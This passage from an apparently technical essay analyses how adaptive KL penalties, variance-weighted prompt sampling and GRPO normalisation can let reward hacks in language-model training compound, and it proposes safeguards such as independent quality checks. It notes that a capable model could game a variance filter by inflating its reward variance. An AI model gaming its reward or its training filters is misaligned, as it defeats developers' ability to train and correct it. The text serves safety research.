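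This argument is compatible with the evidence on noise because the theorem is about how fast training improves the reward it is given, and it would also apply to a checker that accepts hacks. Faster convergence helps when the checker is accurate, but it can speed up overoptimization when the reward is a flawed proxy. The curvature argument also assumes that low variance means the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With a learned reward, low variance may only mean that the responses are equally good. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* identifies another exception, in which a tiny bonus supplies most of the variance in a group.

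### When the signal comes from the flawed reward

Schemes that set β by difficulty have the same problem, because they usually estimate difficulty from the same reward whose errors the penalty is meant to guard against. A reward hack can make an unsolved prompt look solved, and a reward model that underrates good answers can make an easy prompt look hard. The effect of either error depends on which prompts get the looser penalty.

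A small calculation shows how the two errors interact with the two possible rules. Let s be a prompt's average proxy reward, between 0 and 1, and compare a fixed β of 0.2 with

- **looser on hard prompts:** β = 0.1 + 0.2s
- **looser on solved prompts:** β = 0.3 − 0.2s.

Each prompt has its own policy, which stays at the exact optimum while β changes gradually. On the first prompt, a hack earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the reference policy hacks 1% of the time. On the second, the reference policy gives a good answer 60% of the time and a worse one 40% of the time, but the good answer earns 0.2 and the worse one earns 0.4. The table shows the final share of bad responses.

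| Error | Fixed β | Looser on hard prompts | Looser on solved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacked prompt looks solved | 60% | 55%: the error shrinks | 99.5%: the error grows |
| A good answer scores low | 64% | 69%: the error grows | 61%: the error shrinks |

The worst combination is a hacked prompt and a rule that loosens the penalty on solved prompts. As hacks become more common, the average reward rises, which lowers β and makes hacks more common still. The opposite rule limits hacks by tightening the penalty as they become more common. But it starts with a β of about 0.1, at which 99.5% of the optimal policy's responses are hacks, so the hack may spread to other prompts before the penalty tightens.

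The differences in the second row are smaller because both answers score low. The average reward stays between 0.2 and 0.4 whatever the model does, so β can't change enough for the error to compound. Loosening the penalty on hard prompts still speeds up the loss of the good answer. Tightening it preserves more good answers, but would also slow learning if the prompt really were hard.

These results come from calculation rather than measurement. Among existing schemes, FG-ExPO resembles the first rule and ε-DPO the second, but their benchmark results don't show which error is more common in practice.

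### Sampling a prompt just as a hack appears

Variance-based sampling carries a similar risk. Suppose a model never solves a prompt honestly but hacks it 1% of the time. The variance of its binary reward is 0.0099. When the hack rate reaches 50%, the variance is 0.25, so a sampler that weights prompts by variance chooses this one about 25 times as often. The prompt therefore gets the most training while the hack is becoming common. Once nearly every response is a hack, the variance falls and the sampler rarely chooses the prompt, but the hack remains. Dynamic sampling has a similar effect because it keeps a group of otherwise failed responses if one of them is a hack that gets rewarded.

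None of the studies above measured this loop, but Wang, Gui and colleagues acknowledge that a capable model could game their variance filter by inflating the variance of its rewards. They also tested whether the filter can distinguish useful variance from noise. On the navigation game, filtering helped when up to half of the moves were random, but the benefit disappeared when 80% to 100% were random. On one set of prompts with similar variances, filtering lowered success by 5 points.

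The filter has benefits too. In a test on a box-pushing puzzle, training on the quarter of prompts with the highest variance gave a success rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.0% for the quarter with the lowest. Discarding low-variance prompts also removes those where GRPO's division magnifies noise the most. The filter therefore protects a developer from small random errors but increases their exposure to a hack that produces large differences in reward.

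*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes how the two mechanisms can combine. Some implementations of dynamic sampling let developers choose which score to use when checking whether all the responses in a group are tied. Eight failed attempts with slightly different length bonuses have identical correctness scores but different combined scores. A filter based on the combined score keeps the group, and dividing by the standard deviation then turns the small differences in bonuses into full-sized advantages.

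### Noise in the estimates

Even with a perfect checker, a few responses give a poor estimate of difficulty. With eight responses and a true solve rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) = 0.18.

If a model solves a prompt half the time, about 29% of groups of eight responses would give an estimated solve rate of 25% or less, or 75% or more. Under the rule β = 0.1 + 0.2s, where s is the estimated solve rate, an estimate one standard error too low or too high would set β to 0.165 or 0.235 instead of 0.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 responses. Hard prompts are a particular problem because a model with a 5% solve rate fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, in which case a developer can't tell a very difficult prompt from an impossible one.

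The standard deviation in GRPO is also an estimate. For eight normally distributed scores, its standard error is about 26% of the true value, so two prompts with the same true standard deviation can get quite different update sizes. GRPO uses the same eight responses to compute the advantages, so one extreme score affects both the standard deviation and the advantages.

Averaging over several visits to a prompt reduces the noise but makes the estimate slower to change. FG-ExPO's running average gives each new result a weight of 0.1, which reduces the standard error from 0.18 to about 0.04 if the solve rate is stable. But if a hack suddenly raises the apparent solve rate from 0% to 100%, the average takes seven visits to pass 50%. If the model sees each prompt about once every 62 steps, as in the SimHack example, seven visits take more than 400 steps.

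### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is a second measure of quality that the policy isn't trained to maximize. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) scores every response in two ways and uses the paired scores to estimate reliability before normalizing the rewards. It then reduces the advantages of groups whose rewards have little support. The paper tested this in two reward-hacking settings, including one where the model could exploit the token interface through which it received its reward. There, STAR-GRPO suppressed the runaway rise in that reward and improved the canonical reward, which served as the reference. This is direct evidence that a reliability estimate can limit hacking during training, though the method would miss any error that both scores share.

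A cheaper version would have people or a stronger judge check a sample of accepted responses. If 20% of the accepted responses in a group of prompts are hacks, a random sample of 20 would include no hacks about 1% of the time. If 5% are hacks, that would happen about 36% of the time. Checking 20 responses would be expensive for every prompt but practical for each domain or type of task. Gui and colleagues tested a related idea by using held-out data to cap N in best-of-N, but their experiment didn't involve training.

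Limiting β reduces the damage from a feedback loop but doesn't remove its cause. In the worst case in the table, keeping β between 0.15 and 0.25 would lower the final hack rate from 99.5% to 89%, still above the 60% with a fixed β. The closest evidence from training is that β-DPO worked better with β averaged over a batch, but that experiment measured win rates, not protection against hacking.

Changing β slowly can prevent overshooting. Under the rule that loosens the penalty on hard prompts, the hack rate ends up alternating between 29% and 85% if the policy reaches its new optimum before each change in β. If β moves only a tenth of the way to its new value each time, the hack rate settles at 55%. Under the opposite rule, slow changes only delay the rise to 99.5%. These figures come from the same simple model, and the studies of adaptive penalties described here don't report testing whether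 slower updates reduce reward hacking.

Another option is to set the coefficients before training, using the reference policy's responses, and keep them fixed. A hack that appears later then can't reduce its own penalty, but the estimates become outdated as the model improves. Pre-PPO fixed its choice of prompts this way, but the study had no comparison run that updated the selection during training.

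Some safeguards for GRPO itself have more experimental support. Developers can subtract each prompt's average reward without dividing by its standard deviation, although the results from GDPO and the navigation game show that this needs testing on the task at hand. For small bonuses, *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* reports that either removing the division or dropping groups in which every attempt failed prevented the collapse in the Dark Room study. Dropping those groups works only if the filter uses correctness rather than the combined score.
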